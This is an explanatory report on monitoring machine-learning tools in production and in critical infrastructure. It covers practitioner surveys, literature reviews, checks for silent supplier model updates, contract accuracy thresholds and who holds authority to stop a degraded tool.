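Three-quarters of respondents who monitor their AI systems had encountered problems, compared with about half of those who don't. Monitoring probably reveals some problems that other teams miss, and is unlikely to cause them. A bad experience may also lead a team to start monitoring. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations, and it leaves out failures that respondents never noticed.

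Silent failures also distort the figures on how quickly problems are fixed. Of the respondents, 44% said it takes one or two days to identify and fix a problem, 16% said less than a day, and about 40% said three days or more. They probably count from the first sign of trouble. If a crack detector misses cracks for six months before anyone notices, and engineers then fix it in an afternoon, its owner could truthfully answer "less than a day".

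Only 34% of respondents, or about 31 people, answered the question about difficulties. Of the difficulties they described, 40% concerned extra work, including dealing with false alarms, 31% concerned setting up monitors, and 8% concerned data problems, including missing ground-truth labels. Naveed and colleagues conclude that missing labels were not a major concern, whereas attendees at the NIST workshops saw them as a barrier. The survey is weak evidence on this point, since 8% of so few answers is probably two or three people. Teams that never check their model's outputs against ground-truth labels may also not realise that they lack them.

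Two literature reviews by the same research group give some check on what people say about their tools. In the first, Naveed and colleagues (2025) found that researchers often overlook the difficulties practitioners face. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) covers 94 sources on systems in live use, 57 of them from outside academic publishing. Of the 94, 78 present a monitoring method or tool. Among those 78, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report a test in live production.

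Most of the 45 sources are websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. One company, Superwise, reports that it has monitored more than ten billion model outputs. This is evidence that customers use the tool, but it doesn't measure how many failures the tool caught or missed.

The later review also found that software usually handles detection and alerting, while people still do most of the work of choosing what to measure, investigating causes and, in many cases, deciding what to do about them. None of the 94 sources describes monitoring a whole system, from data preparation to the use of the output, so a tool that monitors only the model may not show that the model's alerts never reach the defect register.

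### Operators of infrastructure

RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. According to RAND Europe, nobody has a clear picture of where infrastructure operators use AI, how much they depend on it or how well they could recover if it failed. The researchers are combining published material with interviews, surveys and workshops for operators and regulators. They cover energy and water in detail, and food and telecommunications more briefly. The project description does not report any findings.

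The planned framework would measure how exposed organisations are to AI, what makes them fragile, and how mature their safeguards are. This would complement the monitoring of individual tools. For example, if six water companies use the same supplier's pump controller, each company's monitor may show good results for years, yet one faulty update could disrupt all six at once. Seeing that risk in advance requires knowing what all six have installed.

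After a year of research, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that US operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They think safeguards will cost much more if operators add them later.

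Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace staff gradually, which would leave fewer chances for a person to intervene in time or to go back to the old way of working. This prediction matters because a person is the fallback for many of the tools described here. An operator can test for this in its own control room by running one shift a month without the forecasting tool. If the staff's errors grow from one year to the next, the fallback is getting weaker.

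### When the supplier changes the model

If a supplier updates a model without telling the operator, the operator may be relying on test results that no longer hold. The evidence that this happens is indirect. A NIST workshop attendee described the difficulty of keeping up with vendors' rapid releases and checking that new features comply with policy before anyone uses them, but in that case the customer knew about the releases. A respondent to the survey of 91 practitioners blamed poor answers on dependence on outside companies' language models, which may be unreliable after deployment.

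Heyn and colleagues' interviews show why an operator might not notice a change to the model. One interviewee said the model was a black box because the supplier did not want to reveal all the details. Without the model's internal values, a customer cannot build the out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor that did best on undamaged images in the runway test. A customer that has those values must still rebuild the monitor after each update, so it needs to know when updates happen.

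A simple defence is to keep a fixed set of pictures, send them through the system every night and compare the answers with the previous night's. If a model always gives the same answer to the same picture, any difference means that something has changed. With n pictures, and an update that alters a share q of all answers, the chance of noticing is

$$P(\text{at least one difference}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

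A railway that tests with 300 pictures has a 95% chance of detecting an update that alters 1% of the model's answers. If the update alters only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and the railway would need about 3,000 pictures to get back to 95%. Pictures on which the model was nearly undecided make the test more sensitive. The test is less simple for generative models, which can answer the same request differently each time, so the operator has to compare the share of correct answers over many runs.

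A difference shows that the system has changed, but the operator has to repeat the acceptance test to find out whether the change made it better or worse. The operator could also require the supplier to give notice of every update, attach a version number to each output and keep the previous version available. Only one of the 91 practitioners named tracking model versions as a priority. Interest is probably higher than that, because the questionnaire did not list version tracking and the respondent had to write it in.

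### Thresholds that nobody has agreed

The interviewees' complaints about limits and metrics explain why a contract might leave a threshold open, though none is directly about contracts. The supplier doesn't know the conditions on a particular railway, and its operator doesn't know how the model fails. In Malleswaran and Dinakaran's thesis, a function owner complained that customers answer only the question they are asked. Another interviewee thought the parties would have to negotiate even a measure of how varied the training data should be.

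Parties to a contract can also agree on an accuracy figure that shows little about how well a detector works. If one picture in 100 shows a crack, a detector that never reports a crack is 99% accurate and meets a requirement of 98%.

A requirement to find at least 90% of cracks longer than 20 mm is much better, but the parties still have to agree how to test it. Suppose they check the detector every quarter against 100 cracks confirmed by ultrasonic testing. A detector that finds exactly 90% in the long run will miss 11 or more in 42% of quarters by chance, and the supplier will object to paying a penalty each time. If the penalty starts at 16 misses, chance alone triggers it in only 4% of quarters, but the supplier would also avoid it in 13% of quarters if the detection rate had fallen to 80%. The supplier will want the higher limit and the railway the lower one, so the contract has to state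 the promised rate, the sample size and the number of misses that counts as a breach.

The contract also has to specify who pays for the checks. An attendee at the NIST workshops pointed out that developers have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers want to pay for them. A railway that buys the cheapest detector may therefore have to build the monitor and set the baseline itself.

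### Who can stop the tool

An attendee at one of the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Others wanted to know who is responsible for putting an incident right, and what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly. These questions show that some people who work with AI monitoring have no settled answer, but they don't measure how often an alarm goes unanswered because nobody has the authority to respond.

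The choice of threshold and the authority to stop the tool belong together, because both depend on weighing two costs. Let C be the cost of switching the tool off for a day and L the expected loss from running it for a day when it has degraded. If p is the probability that it has degraded, stopping is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a day of extra manual inspections costs £10,000, and a day of relying on a degraded detector costs £200,000 on average, including the small chance of a derailment. The railway should stop relying on the detector as soon as it thinks degradation is more than 5% likely, even though the detector will usually turn out to have been working. A shift manager whose budget pays for the inspections but not for a derailment has a reason to wait for overwhelming evidence. The decision should therefore go to someone who is responsible for both costs, or the organisation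 should make it in advance so that the shift manager only has to carry it out.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which restricted freeway driving, has this authority over the company's cars. The Austin school district could only ask.

The American waiver for automated track inspection requires a railroad to return to the normal inspection schedule if there are too many geometry defects, whatever its managers think of the system. But the railroad needs enough inspectors to do the extra work, and if it has let half of them go, it cannot hire and train replacements in a week.
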